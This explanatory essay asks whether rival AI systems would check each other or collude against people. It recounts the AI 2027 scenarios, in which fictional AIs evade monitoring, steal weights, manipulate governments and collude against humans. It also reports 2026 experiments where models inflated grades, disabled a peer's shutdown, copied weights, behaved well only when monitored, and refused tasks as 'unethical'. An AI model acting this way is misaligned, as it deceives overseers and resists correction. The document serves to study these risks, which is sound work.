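*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes two AIs that get around this problem. The scenario follows AI development month by month until people lose control of it, with a second, happier ending in which they keep control. Kokotajlo and colleagues based it on trend forecasts, expert comments and about 25 tabletop exercises. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for superhuman AI to arrive, though their median dates were later. The scenario is not evidence, but it can help check whether each actor has a reason to do what the plot requires.

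A fictional American company, OpenBrain, is two months ahead of its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In September 2027 OpenBrain's researchers find signs that its newest model, Agent-4, is working against them. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using it, partly because stopping could give China the lead. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests rather than follow the company's rules.

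By December Agent-5 could plausibly attempt an open coup, but people could probably still switch it off. This outside check prevents a coup but doesn't stop Agent-5 from making itself indispensable to officials. By mid-2028 Agent-5 advises the government, directs OpenBrain's computers and is transforming the economy.

DeepCent's new model, DeepCent-2, is the only observer that fully understands the situation, because Agent-5 is doing what DeepCent-2 would do in its place. DeepCent-2 is less capable than Agent-5 but could presumably cause trouble, for instance by warning the Chinese leadership. But DeepCent-2 is also misaligned. Warning its government about AI treachery might lead the government to examine it more closely, and if people won, they would control it. The two AIs want somewhat different things, but both can do better without human interference, so they agree to support each other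 against people.

In these scenarios, rival AI systems collude, meaning they cooperate against the people who rely on them to act separately. The scenarios are fictional, but researchers have begun to test whether existing AI systems protect one another.

From the outside, the two AIs still look like enemies. Agent-5 tells the American military that China is using DeepCent's models to build terrifying weapons, and the Chinese AIs tell Beijing the same about the United States. Each government gives its AI more control over weapons and sets up special economic zones with few legal restrictions on building factories. By the end of 2028 these zones are producing a million robots a month. The arms race gives both AIs the armies and factories they had lacked, though an observer who believed in the balance of power might have been reassured that the two countries were keeping each other in check.

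The governments make peace in 2029. A single successor, Consensus-1, will replace both AIs, which design it together. Its goals are a compromise between those of the two misaligned AIs, which wanted to avoid fighting each other, but the public believes it will want America, China and everyone else to flourish. In 2030, Consensus-1 kills nearly all humans with biological weapons because they are in the way of its expanding factories.

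### Why neither side can safely cheat

A deal between rival AIs would be worthless if either could accept the other's concessions and then attack. The deal needs a credible commitment, a promise that others can believe because breaking it is impossible or would hurt whoever broke it. Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest that two superintelligences could create one by gradually handing their power to an AI they designed together.

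1. The two AIs agree on terms and build a new AI whose main goal is to carry them out.
2. Each inspects the design, so that neither can hide a loyalty to itself in it.
3. Both sides then replace their old systems with the new AI in small steps, and watch to make sure that the other is keeping pace.
4. Each step moves some of a side's computers, factories and weapons from an AI that would follow its orders to one that would enforce the treaty against it.

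In their example, one side breaks the agreement when the replacement is 30% complete. It then has to fight the 30% of its own infrastructure that already runs the new AI and all of its opponent's infrastructure. If each side began with a strength of 100, the side that cheats has 70 left and faces 130. Cheating before the first step would have meant 100 against 100, and cheating at the halfway point would mean 50 against 150, so the temptation to cheat shrinks as the handover goes on.

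Hiding some old computers is possible but dangerous, because once the new AI runs most of a country's systems, those systems will search for the hidden computers and expose them.

The mechanism is less secure when the two sides are unequal. A side with a strength of 200 against 100 could still gain by cheating after replacing 10% of its systems, since it would have 180 against 120. Its advantage disappears at 25%, where it would have 150 against 150. With a lead of three to one, the advantage disappears at 33%, and after the halfway point no lead is large enough to make cheating worthwhile. The weaker side therefore has most to fear at the beginning and might insist that the stronger one go first. Real military strength doesn't add up this neatly, and some computers matter much more than others. In the happier ending of *AI 2027*, the two sides can replace their most important chips first,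 so a side that betrayed the deal even at an early stage would lose a lot.

Honest governments could use the same method. If engineers knew how to make a superintelligence follow a company's rules, they could make it follow a treaty instead, and neither country would have to trust the other. In the race ending, international monitors watch the chips being replaced, but they can't tell what goals the AI on the new chips has. The two AIs that designed it can, so the agreement binds them to each other but gives people no protection.

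### A scenario with an aligned rival

In a response to the scenario, Gatlen asks why only one American company matters in it. Gatlen quotes Alexander's answer that AI will speed up its own development so much that even a small lead in time will become a large lead in ability, and replies that this should have ruled out DeepCent too. Gatlen also expects competitors to stay close, because they can use OpenBrain's released models and hire its staff, and because the largest technology companies have enough political influence to stop the government from favouring one of them.

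AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a scenario about such a race. It keeps the dates and several of the characters but adds two American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, only one month behind OpenBrain. Agent-4 also resists being shut down. Alignment is slightly easier and the American government is somewhat more competent, and both changes help people. AI also has more power to persuade and manipulate, which mostly does not help them.

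More companies make for more varied AIs. Elaris finds that its models misbehave in ways that are harder to catch when they stop reasoning in readable text, so it keeps their reasoning readable until it has better tools for examining them. Its model Elara-3 turns out to be aligned. The scenario's main author admits to being more optimistic about this than the rest of the group.

After a whistleblower reveals the suspicions about Agent-4, the President orders Agent-4 and its rival, Elara-3, to test each other. This is close to what one would want from a rival AI. In a week, Elara-3 can run hundreds of tests that would take human researchers months to devise, and it becomes increasingly confident that Agent-4 is misaligned. But Agent-4 has already removed the most incriminating records, and it points out anything suspicious in Elara-3's behaviour. The human experts can't settle the matter, but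 they judge Agent-4 more likely than not to be misaligned, and the President has it shut down, at the risk of losing the race to China.

The decision comes too late, because Agent-4 has prepared for it. Escaping alone would have left it with few computers and no powerful allies, so it used its role in OpenBrain's security to let Chinese hackers steal its weights. At DeepCent, an earlier Chinese model, Deep-1, was already running most of the research. Deep-1 was also misaligned, and it evaded the company's monitoring to talk to the stolen copy of Agent-4.

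Agent-4 knew how to make AI more capable, which Deep-1 did not, but it lacked the computers and the government's trust that Deep-1 had. They mixed hundreds of thousands of copies of themselves throughout DeepCent's operations, so that each depended on the other. Deep-1 improved so much that DeepCent renamed it Deep-2. After the American findings, DeepCent froze its copies of Agent-4 as a precaution, but Agent-4 had already sent others to cryptocurrency-mining farms and small data centres around the world.

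### An AI that recruits governments

Agent-4 now needs patrons. It publishes its weights wherever it can, so that any government with enough computers can run it, and contacts the leaders of several dozen countries. It tells them that the United States shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance. It says they needn't trust it completely, since they can see what it does and switch it off, and that if they refuse, they will fall behind the countries that accept. It also tells some leaders how they would benefit personally and politically.

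The offer appeals most to countries without a leading AI of their own. America and China can reject Agent-4 because they have alternatives. Many other governments are afraid that a superintelligent American AI would leave them permanently subordinate, and Agent-4 and Deep-2 spread stories online to make them more afraid.

The United States responds with penalties and a large bribe. Governments that host Agent-4 face trade restrictions and lose their diplomats in Washington. Those that reject it can share 15% of America's AI computing power and use an advanced version of Elara-3, provided they let American inspectors search their large data centres for Agent-4. In return, America opens its own data centres to inspection. Its closest allies also get votes on some of the most important decisions about American AI.

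All of those allies and a number of other countries accept. More than a dozen refuse, including Russia, India, Brazil, Iran and Pakistan, because the offer would leave them dependent on the United States, which would still control the computing power and has made no promise to share later models. A copy of Agent-4 on their own machines seems to give them real independence, but Agent-4 hides ways into their military software. It also helps criminal gangs, which makes governments more eager for its help with policing.

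Britain in 1956 could get dollars from almost no one but the United States, whereas Agent-4 has over a dozen host governments that don't act together. If one of them switches Agent-4 off, it can keep running under the others, and that government loses a powerful assistant while its neighbours keep theirs. Stopping Agent-4 is therefore a collective good, much like stopping a rising empire.

By late November Agent-4 and Deep-2 put their chance of taking over the world at only 10%, and much of that chance depends on turning people against each other. Waiting would lower their odds, because America's larger supply of computers will soon make Elara-3 much more capable than either of them, so they decide to force a crisis. On 4 December an Iranian drone swarm hits an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China warn that further American progress could justify a nuclear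 response. Agent-4 and Deep-2 are encouraging these threats, though states could make them without any AI involvement.

America destroys much of Iran's drone infrastructure and then stops. Deep-2 and Agent-4 conclude that they probably won't get their world war, so they secretly contact Elara-3 and propose a settlement. They would call off their attack and leave Earth alone. In return, Deep-2 would receive 50% of the resources of space and Agent-4 would receive 25%. Elara-3 would manage the remaining 25% on behalf of the United States and its allies. Deep-2 would get twice as much as Agent-4 because it has more computers and the backing of China, which is much stronger than any of Agent-4's hosts.

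Elara-3 reports the whole conversation to the White House, which accepts the deal. The other governments learn only of an arms-control treaty. A new Consensus-1 will enforce the treaty in public and the division of space in secret, but it needs special chips that will take about a year to make. For the first few months, the countries shut down roughly 90% of the world's AI computing power and cut the fast connections between the remaining chips. They then switch to less drastic checks on servers and gradually bring the data centres back into use. Intelligence agencies search for hidden data centres, and America watches closely for biological weapons. The agreement holds, and people and AIs later expand into space, each within their own share.

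### What people keep

| Ending | Who bargains | What people keep |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, race | Two misaligned AIs | Almost nothing; nearly everyone dies in 2030 |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, slowdown | An aligned AI and a weaker misaligned one | Earth and most of the resources of space |
| AI Futures Project | An aligned AI and two misaligned ones | Earth and a quarter of the resources of space |

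In the slowdown ending, the committee votes to stop and investigate, and OpenBrain replaces Agent-4 with more transparent models. These models lead to an aligned superintelligence called Safer-4. DeepCent-2 secretly tells Safer-4 that it doesn't care about China and would like to trade. The two AIs divide space roughly according to their strength, and Safer-4 reports the deal to the White House.

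The number of rivals matters much less than their goals. In the race ending, a capable competitor knows exactly what the leading AI is doing, but this doesn't help people because neither AI is acting on their behalf. People do best when an aligned AI represents them and is stronger than its rivals. Safer-4 is stronger than DeepCent-2 and gets most of space. Elara-3 has only a narrow lead and faces opponents with biological weapons, so it settles for a quarter.

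The benefits also do not reach everyone. In the 2026 scenario, Elara-3 later helps to overthrow China's government and bring other countries into a world government led by the United States. Deep-2, which Chinese leaders had trusted to advise them, had betrayed them. An aligned AI elsewhere gives some protection to people who depend on a misaligned one, but the aligned AI's owners may not share those people's interests.

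The favourable endings also depend on the writers' choices. In published comments on the 2026 scenario, Kokotajlo calls its sequence of upheaval and grand treaty "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic," although similar things often happen in the tabletop exercises his group runs. He suggests that America might instead have kept racing and won everything, or that there might have been a third world war. The scenario's main author thinks the treaty could just as plausibly have collapsed, and chose the version in which it held partly because that version was easier to work out. Both scenarios use Consensus-1, but the second took it from the first after other endings ran into problems, so the resemblance only weakly supports the idea.

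### Whether two AIs could combine their goals

The idea of a merger is older than either scenario. *values handshakes*, a page on the forum LessWrong, describes two superintelligences that can both predict how a war between them would end. Fighting would then be pointless, and a desperate loser might destroy much of what the winner wanted. They could instead merge into one AI that holds the values of both, weighted by how strong each AI was.

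In the simplest mathematical version, each AI has a utility function, a formula that assigns a number to every outcome according to how much the AI values it. If these are *U*₁ and *U*₂, the successor tries to make

*w* × *U*₁ + (1 − *w*) × *U*₂

as large as possible. The weight *w* reflects the first AI's bargaining power. If it had a 60% chance of winning a war, for example, *w* might be 0.6.

Gatlen doubts that real AIs could do this. The values of an AI trained on text and tasks aren't written out as a formula, and they may be so entangled with the rest of the network that nobody can extract them in a reasonable time. Gatlen guesses, without a calculation, that there is a 90% chance that Agent-5 would need more than a year to extract and transplant its own values with over 99% accuracy. Two AIs would then have to reconcile their values and build a successor that reliably kept them. The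 work might take long enough for people to notice or for a stronger competitor to appear.

Another problem arises if Agent-5 is much more capable than DeepCent-2, because DeepCent-2 may be unable to tell whether the joint design contains a trick. Gatlen compares this to what economists call a lemon problem. A buyer who can't tell a sound used car from a defective one will pay little for either, so an honest seller may refuse to sell. DeepCent-2 might likewise demand such a large share to cover the risk of deception that Agent-5 would prefer to fight.

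Gatlen suggests that the two AIs might gamble instead. Suppose a war would have a 50% chance of destroying both AIs, a 40% chance of Agent-5 winning and a 10% chance of DeepCent-2 winning. They could hold a lottery with an 80% chance of deleting DeepCent-2 and a 20% chance of deleting Agent-5.

| | War | Lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-5 in control | 40% | 80% |
| DeepCent-2 in control | 10% | 20% |
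| Both destroyed | 50% | 0% |

The lottery doubles each AI's chance of winning, and neither has to merge its values with the other's. But the loser would have every reason to refuse deletion or keep a hidden copy, and no stronger authority exists to enforce the result. So the lottery has its own commitment problem, as Gatlen points out.

These objections are strongest against a merger of values. *AI 2027* partly anticipates them, because Agent-5 comes from Agent-4's long effort to understand its own mind and rewrite much of it as readable code. Agent-5 might therefore be able to state what it wants, but it is much less clear that DeepCent-2 could do the same or check Agent-5's work.

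A treaty over resources is easier because the rival AIs don't have to combine their values into one set. In the 2026 scenario, Agent-4, Deep-2 and Elara-3 keep their separate goals, and Consensus-1 only has to enforce limits on who may use which part of space. Engineers would still have to make it obey those rules, and even in the story the AIs aren't entirely sure that they have succeeded.

A failed merger between misaligned AIs isn't necessarily good for people. A lottery would still leave a misaligned AI in control, and a war might kill people who had no part in it. The failure would help people most if one AI exposed the other while people could still act on what they learned.

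### What each side needs from a bargain

Two AIs need much less trust to collude for a few months than to divide the universe forever. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, when Agent-4 and Deep-1 first meet, the best policy for each is to "cooperate while advantageous, then defect once I can unilaterally seize power." Neither can seize power alone, so the partnership lasts without the two having to agree on anything beyond their next steps.

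It stops being enough when one side expects to grow much stronger. By December Elara-3 is becoming superintelligent, and could then easily defeat Agent-4 and Deep-2. They therefore need a settlement that will bind it later, and must get one while they can still do serious harm. Elara-3 has a similar worry, since there is a smaller chance that Agent-4 and Deep-2 will develop a decisive weapon. Because of Fearon's commitment problem, both sides have a reason to negotiate quickly if they can find a way to enforce the result. If they can't, the side that expects to fall behind has a reason to attack.

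Until the special chips are ready, the only security comes from verifying that the other side is doing what it promised. Inspectors can see whether a data centre is dark or a cable is cut more easily than whether someone has hidden a virus in a laboratory, so the treaty requires a lot of surveillance. The crude measures are expensive, and some people in the scenario fear that the economy will collapse. The AIs accept them for the first few months because they expect cheaper checks, and eventually Consensus-1, to replace them.

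The deal guarantees Agent-4 and Deep-2 75% of space and leaves Elara-3 with 25%. If Agent-4 and Deep-2 have a 10% chance of taking everything by force, the deal is worth far more to them than fighting. It looks bad for Elara-3, which could expect 90% of space from a war, before subtracting the damage, if it won in all the remaining cases. For an AI that valued every galaxy equally, accepting 25% would make sense only if the war destroyed most of what it was fighting for.

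Elara-3 accepts because it cares about the people who would die and would rather have a smaller share than risk losing everything. Agent-4 and Deep-2 are much more willing to gamble. They expect to become irrelevant if they do nothing, so the threat of destruction adds little to the cost *c* that might otherwise restrain them. An aligned AI's concern for people makes it worth having as a rival to a misaligned one, but it also gives the misaligned one something to threaten.

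Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* treats such threats as a general obstacle to good bargains. A group could commit to producing something that others hate unless they give it more resources. If the others give in, they lose those resources, even if the threat was a bluff. If they refuse and the threat was real, the terrible outcome may happen. Trade is also harder between groups that each think twice as many resources are twice as good, because every galaxy one gains is a full loss to the other. The deal over space works partly because the misaligned AIs care little about Earth, while people care about it a lot.

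People could in principle make such bargains themselves instead of relying on an AI. In the 2026 scenario, the United States, China and a handful of other countries with a lot of computing power sign the treaty. But only the American government knows what Consensus-1 will really enforce, and the other signatories are too far behind Agent-4 and Deep-2 to find out. People can check only the simple physical parts of the treaty for themselves, such as the inspections and the devices that show whether a server is training a new AI. AI Futures Project notes that these work in the story only because people had invested in them before the crisis.

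## Experiments on whether AI systems act against one another

In the fictional treaties, people's fate depended on whether a rival AI worked for them or made a deal with its opponent. Researchers have argued for years about which is more likely, and in 2026 several groups published experiments on existing models. These experiments mostly concern the second condition of an outside check, which is that an AI must be willing to expose another, not just able to.

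### The dispute over collusion

In *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022) says he thinks people cannot use one superintelligence to restrain another. If there were 20 of them with different goals, he expects that "the 20 superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humanity," because each could reason about the others' code well enough to know which promises they would keep, and people could not.

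In Yudkowsky's example, people ask an AI that secretly wants to fill the universe with staples to design a piece of nanotechnology. A second AI, which secretly wants paperclips, checks the design. The designer could commit to sharing half the universe with any checker that let a dangerous design through. If the checker could verify that commitment, both AIs would gain by deceiving people. Yudkowsky adds that human-level intelligences could not do this kind of verification.

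Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, replied in 2022 that this does not hold for every arrangement of AIs. People can decide how many systems to use, what each one knows and which of them can communicate. In a later essay, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he asks what would make collusion "a losing strategy" for even the most self-interested superintelligence. He thinks collusion is easiest among a few similar AIs that can talk freely and deal with each other repeatedly, and harder among many AIs with different training and opposed tasks, especially if a single defector can ruin the plot.

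Suppose 20 AIs check a design with a hidden danger, and each independently has a 10% chance of reporting it. A plot to hide the danger succeeds only if all 20 keep quiet. For an AI that keeps quiet, the chance that the other 19 do too is 0.9¹⁹, or about 14%. If it gains nothing from a failed plot, keeping quiet is the better choice only when success is worth more than seven times the reward for reporting. States often failed to stop a rising power because each left the work to others. The same weakness would help people here, because the AIs would be the ones trying to hold a coalition together.

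The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the 20 AIs choose independently. If they were copies that always made the same choice, an AI that kept quiet could be sure the others would too. AIs that could predict each other's choices would also face less risk from defectors.

Drexler would give some of the AIs opposed tasks, such as finding faults in the others' work. Yudkowsky's answer was that two AIs can want very different things and still gain by cooperating. Say that two AIs can cover for each other, which gives each an even chance of ruling the world, or expose each other, after which people shut both down. Ruling is worth 1 to each AI and a shutdown is worth 0. An AI that is indifferent to its rival's goals values the rival's victory at 0, so a cover-up is worth

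0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5,

which is better than a shutdown. If it wants exactly the opposite of what its rival wants, it values the rival's victory at −1, and a cover-up is worth

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.

The motive to collude disappears only in the second case, and Yudkowsky thinks that nobody can control an AI's goals precisely enough to produce that case. But the example assumes that people shut down the AI that tells the truth along with the one that doesn't. If people promised to keep the honest one running and give it something worth more than 0.5, even indifferent rivals would have a reason to report each other, as long as they believed the promise.

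### The case for many AIs

Several AIs of similar strength might exist because no company had gained much of a lead. A company with a lead might also build several on purpose and set them against one another. *A Common Sense Case for Mutually Misaligned AGIs Allying* raises this possibility too.

Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and novelist born in Egypt under a dictatorship, regards concentrated power as the greatest risk from AI. *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (Naam, 2026) argues for "plural AI", meaning broad access to many different models. Naam argues that competition between companies makes a monopoly less likely, that models anyone can download make it even less likely, and that broad access helps defenders secure their own computers. He would also like developers to use each other's models "to check each other's AIs." His *Two AI Futures to Choose From* contrasts this with a world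 that has a single, extremely powerful AI, where safety would depend on how well its makers had designed it.

There are other arguments for variety. People who could not defeat a superintelligence themselves might still decide a conflict between two equally strong ones by taking a side. A debate between two AIs is also more convincing if their designs are unrelated, because they are less likely to be deceiving the audience together. Security engineers already rely on a similar principle in the operating-system core seL4, which gives each component access only to what it needs, so an attacker who breaks into one part does not get the rest. Autonomous systems built on seL4 withstood a test by DARPA, the US military's research agency.

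Naam and Yudkowsky disagree partly about how dangerous a single AI could be. Naam would reconsider if he believed that a model by itself "could pose a material extinction risk," and Yudkowsky is convinced that one could. Naam's mutual checks suit a world in which people can survive a few failures and learn from them, and even there the checks would work only if the models judged each other honestly.

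### Models that protect a peer

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) gave eight AI models ordinary office tasks in six scenarios where honest work would lead to the shutdown of another AI, the "peer". The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, and three models from Chinese companies (DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 4.7). Nobody asked the models to protect the peer or offered them anything for doing so.

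| The model's task | Why the peer was at risk | Misbehaviour the researchers looked for |
|---|---|---|
| Grade the peer on a year of financial results | Steady losses called for the lowest grade, which meant shutdown | Inflating the grade |
| Score 20 of the peer's answers | The answers were too poor to pass | Inflating the score |
| Score the answers, with access to the shutdown settings | The answers were too poor to pass | Disabling the shutdown |
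| Score the answers and carry out any shutdown, with or without monitoring | The answers were too poor to pass | Behaving honestly only under monitoring |
| Move recent files off a server that was about to close | The file holding the peer's weights was too old to qualify | Moving the weights anyway |
| Delete files from a server | The peer's weights were on it | Saving the weights elsewhere |

The models learned about the peer from a record of their past work together. The record included a trust score out of 10, which was 9.5 for a cooperative peer, 5.2 for a mixed one and 2.1 for an uncooperative one. In some versions, the model found this record in a company file while doing its task. In others, its instructions mentioned the relationship too, or it retrieved a summary from its memory before it started.

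All eight models protected their peers to some extent, even peers they recognised as uncooperative, but they protected cooperative peers more often. The highest rate, which was not typical, was 99%. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports some results from an earlier version of the study, which tested seven models. Gemini 3 Flash disabled a peer's shutdown in 99.7% of trials when it had worked well with that peer, and Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights to another server in up to 97% of trials. The researchers also tried the copying scenarios in software that companies use to run AI agents, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still copied the weights frequently.

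Claude Haiku 4.5 instead openly refused tasks that would lead to a peer's shutdown, called them "unethical", and argued that the peer deserved an appeal. People can overrule an open refusal or give the job to another model. An inflated score is a more serious problem for anyone who wants one AI to check another, because the people reading it don't know that anything is wrong.

Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the research, told Kahn that her team does not understand why the models did this. Possible explanations include role-playing, patterns in the training text, an overly broad idea of harm learned in safety training, and a real motive to preserve the peer. According to Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), the team uses "peer-preservation" only as "a descriptive label" and does not claim that the models have genuine intentions.

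The name of the fictional company in the tests makes role-playing a more plausible explanation. It was called OpenBrain, like the company in *AI 2027*, so a model trained on that scenario might have continued a familiar story about scheming AIs. The prompts are a less likely cause. Google DeepMind found in March 2026 that the resistance to shutdown reported in earlier studies depended largely on instructions that stressed the importance of the assigned goal, and almost disappeared without them. Song said that her team's prompts contained no such instructions.

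### How a peer affects self-preservation

A second AI can also change how the first responds to its own shutdown. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang had GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3 make shutdown decisions. Sometimes a model evaluated itself with no mention of another AI, sometimes it evaluated itself knowing that a peer existed, and sometimes it evaluated the peer. Potter and colleagues made a similar comparison with Gemini 3 Pro.

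| Model | Experiment | Self-preservation when alone | Self-preservation with a peer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yang | 1% | 43% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Yang | 2% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Potter and colleagues | 1% | 31% |

The two experiments used different tasks, so the rows do not show which model is most affected. The increases are large in each case. In some of their written reasoning, the models treated their own survival as something the peer needed. Kahn reports that Gemini 3 Flash, for example, reasoned that if it were shut down, its peer would "lose its partner".

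Not every model behaved this way. Yang found three patterns: models worked around the shutdown, refused on ethical grounds or complied fully. But the result complicates the idea of making an AI safer by adding another to watch it. An AI that came to see its monitor as a partner might become harder to switch off than it was without a monitor.

### When the peer is a person

Another group of researchers repeated the experiment with five of the eight models and, in most scenarios, also found more protection for peers with a better record. Their rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original ones. Results were least stable for Gemini 3 Flash, the model that produced the 99.7% figure. The second group's rates for it differed from the original ones by more than 20 points, and when Potter's team reran it with the same set-up, the results differed from the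 team's own published figures. Google may have changed the model behind its online service in the meantime.

The group then replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would be fired after a low score, and kept everything else the same, including the history of trust. Across the four models in this test, people and AIs received about the same protection, with no significant difference.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the models were showing solidarity with other AIs, because they should then have done more for an AI than for a person with the same record. They may instead have been reluctant to harm any colleague, which would fit the explanation that safety training had given them too broad an idea of harm. Results from four models and one way of presenting the history cannot rule out a small preference for other AIs, but the large effects in the original study can evidently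 occur without one.

The result is much weaker evidence that one AI can reliably judge another. An AI monitor that passes failing work out of kindness is unreliable, even if it is equally kind to everyone. Berkeley RDI warns that such a monitor could become reluctant to report failures or recommend a shutdown. That reluctance would lower *p*, the probability that anyone responds, in the inequality *p* × *c* > *b*. The same kindness might lead an AI to protect people from another AI, but nobody has tested that.

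In 99% of the cases where Kimi K2.5 saved a peer's weights, it noted in its reasoning that this conflicted with its instructions and gave a justification, so it had not simply misunderstood the task. More reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash more protective of its peers, but made Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2 less protective.

Larger models may be less prone to protecting their peers. In the Qwen3.5 family, which ranges from 2 billion to 397 billion parameters, this behaviour generally declined with size, though not steadily. The larger models may have learned more from safety training, or they may have been better at recognising a test.

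Further training did not remove the behaviour from OLMo-3-7B, a small model whose developers publish copies from different stages of its training. The combined rate of misbehaviour was 16.3, 17.5 and 15.1 at three successive stages. Over these stages, the rate of copying weights fell from 9.1 to 2.8, while the rate of behaving well only when monitored rose from 0.7 to 5.0. A developer who had measured only the copying would have thought the training was working well, though these results come from a single small model.

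Models may be more loyal to their own family of models than to AIs in general. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, put five models in seven settings and measured whether they acted as though other models' welfare mattered. Claude Opus 4.8 did so the most, for instance by supporting an agent that expressed distress. Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more regard for models of their own family than for others. Cassel and colleagues cannot tell whether concern for the other model caused the behaviour. If the pattern holds in other settings, a developer who wants an AI checked strictly should use another company's model to check it.

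### Agents that get in each other's way

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments in which swarms of Claude agents showed sabotage and failures of coordination as well as collusion. Agents work together efficiently when one uses another as a tool, making a clear request and getting a clear answer. They have more trouble when the others are long-lived peers with their own goals and nobody is in charge.

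Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba on everyday tasks in which several simulated users had to share a resource, such as a computing budget or the money for a group food order. In all four test environments, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people, and some teams stalled as they grew.

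These results count against the idea that AIs will automatically act as one, and the stalling fits Drexler's view that large groups are harder to hold together. But agents that fail to coordinate a food order are mostly showing a lack of skill, which developers are trying hard to correct. Some of the remedies were simple. Naming a team leader and stating priorities clearly helped agents share a budget. Blocking agents from ordering until they had read their messages rescued more of the failed food orders than running them again.

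The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 coordinated much better. Laurmaa explains in *Peer pressure works on AI agents* (2026) that hundreds of them used a shared software cache as a message board. They came from one developer and could communicate freely, two conditions that Drexler lists as making collusion easy. Cassel and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether the agents acted partly out of concern for each other.

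Collusion may not require concern of any kind. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which pricing algorithms in the same market learned to keep prices above the competitive level without explicitly communicating. Each algorithm learned only which prices were profitable. Two AI inspectors that regularly checked each other's work might similarly learn that leniency brings leniency in return.

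There is less evidence of AIs exposing each other. The closest case in these experiments is the group of models in Yang's study that complied fully with a shutdown, and so at least did not obstruct people. But to work as an outside check, a rival AI might have to report a danger that nobody had asked about, and these tests gave models no opportunity to do that.

### Shared mistakes

Even honest rival AIs could miss the same things. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examines how often different models make the same mistake, using multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one run by Hugging Face and the other by Stanford University. Because two good models agree on many questions by both being right, the researchers took only the questions that both models got wrong and counted how often they had chosen the same wrong answer. On a question with four options,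 two models that pick wrong answers at random will match a third of the time.

The researchers found that errors were substantially correlated across models, and more so for more accurate models. As AI checkers improve, each therefore makes fewer mistakes, but a larger share of its remaining mistakes are ones the others make too.

Suppose three AIs inspect dangerous designs and each misses 10% of them. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only 0.1% of the designs (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if half of each AI's misses come from a blind spot they all share, at least 5% of the designs will get past all three, which is at least 50 times as many. A fourth AI with the same blind spot would miss that 5% too.

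Answering exam questions is very different from judging whether another AI is lying, and models' errors could be less correlated on the second task. The correlation could also matter more, because a misaligned AI could look for the models' shared blind spot and put its dangerous designs there. Either way, buying models from several companies does not guarantee the diversity that Drexler's argument needs. A developer choosing an AI inspector might find that a model from the same family is too lenient and that a competitor's model still shares the inspected AI's blind spots.

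### From present models to future rivals

Trivedi and colleagues argue that fixed tests reveal little about how an AI will behave among others that adapt to it, because the test stays the same when the AI improves. The peer-preservation scenarios have this limitation because the peer is a set of records, answers and weights that cannot offer a deal, make a threat or retaliate. Even the uncooperative peer is only difficult to work with and does not compete for the model's computers. The scenarios therefore measure how lenient a model is towards another AI and don't test whether it would bargain with one.

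Future AIs could be more or less willing to act against each other than present models are. An AI that stood to gain a competitor's chips and customers might readily report that competitor. One that could verify a competitor's promises might find collusion much more attractive. Berkeley RDI expects that lasting memory could strengthen peer-preservation, because agents would build relationships over time. Lasting memory could equally let agents remember who had betrayed them.

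Yudkowsky's prediction is about AIs that can verify each other's commitments, so evidence from today's models can't refute it. In his exchange with Drexler, he accepted that relatively weak AIs might fail to cooperate with one another, but asked how people would use them to protect the world from stronger ones six months later.

Drexler answered that AIs that are excellent at limited tasks could make the world harder to overthrow before stronger AIs arrived. They could design defences, plan their construction and test them against simulated attacks. The defenders would move first and could gather far more physical resources than any later attacker. Yudkowsky thought it safer to build one AI that worked on a single engineering problem and never thought about minds, because AIs that spy on each other have to become good at reasoning about deception.

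Drexler's plan would need AIs not much more capable than today's to inspect each other's work honestly, so even ordinary leniency could seriously damage it. Developers can test for leniency by giving an inspector work they already know is bad, much as Potter and colleagues did. But an inspector that recognised the test could mark that work strictly and the rest leniently.

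## An economic model of superintelligences competing for human output

A rival AI that would never report a competitor might still protect people by competing for what they produce. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, works out when this could happen. Thompson starts from the pessimistic assumptions that the AI is superintelligent, gives no weight to human welfare and wants to acquire as much as it can, then asks whether it would ever profit from leaving people anything.

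The economist Tyler Cowen shared an earlier version of Thompson's paper on Marginal Revolution, in *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* (2025). Cowen had been asking for serious models of AI catastrophe and complained that the people who predict catastrophe were not supplying them. He presented the paper as a contribution to a literature that still had to be built.

In Thompson's running example, an AI wants to make paperclips and needs zinc, which people own. It can buy the zinc or steal it. Thompson analyses this choice in four games, each putting people in a weaker position than the last.

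### While people can still punish theft

In the first game, the AI decides whether to trade or steal. If it steals, people decide whether to punish it. They can take the zinc back and fine the AI, limit its electricity and computing, cut off its internet access, or keep a deposit it paid as security. Any of these would leave the AI worse off than honest trade, so it won't steal if it expects punishment.

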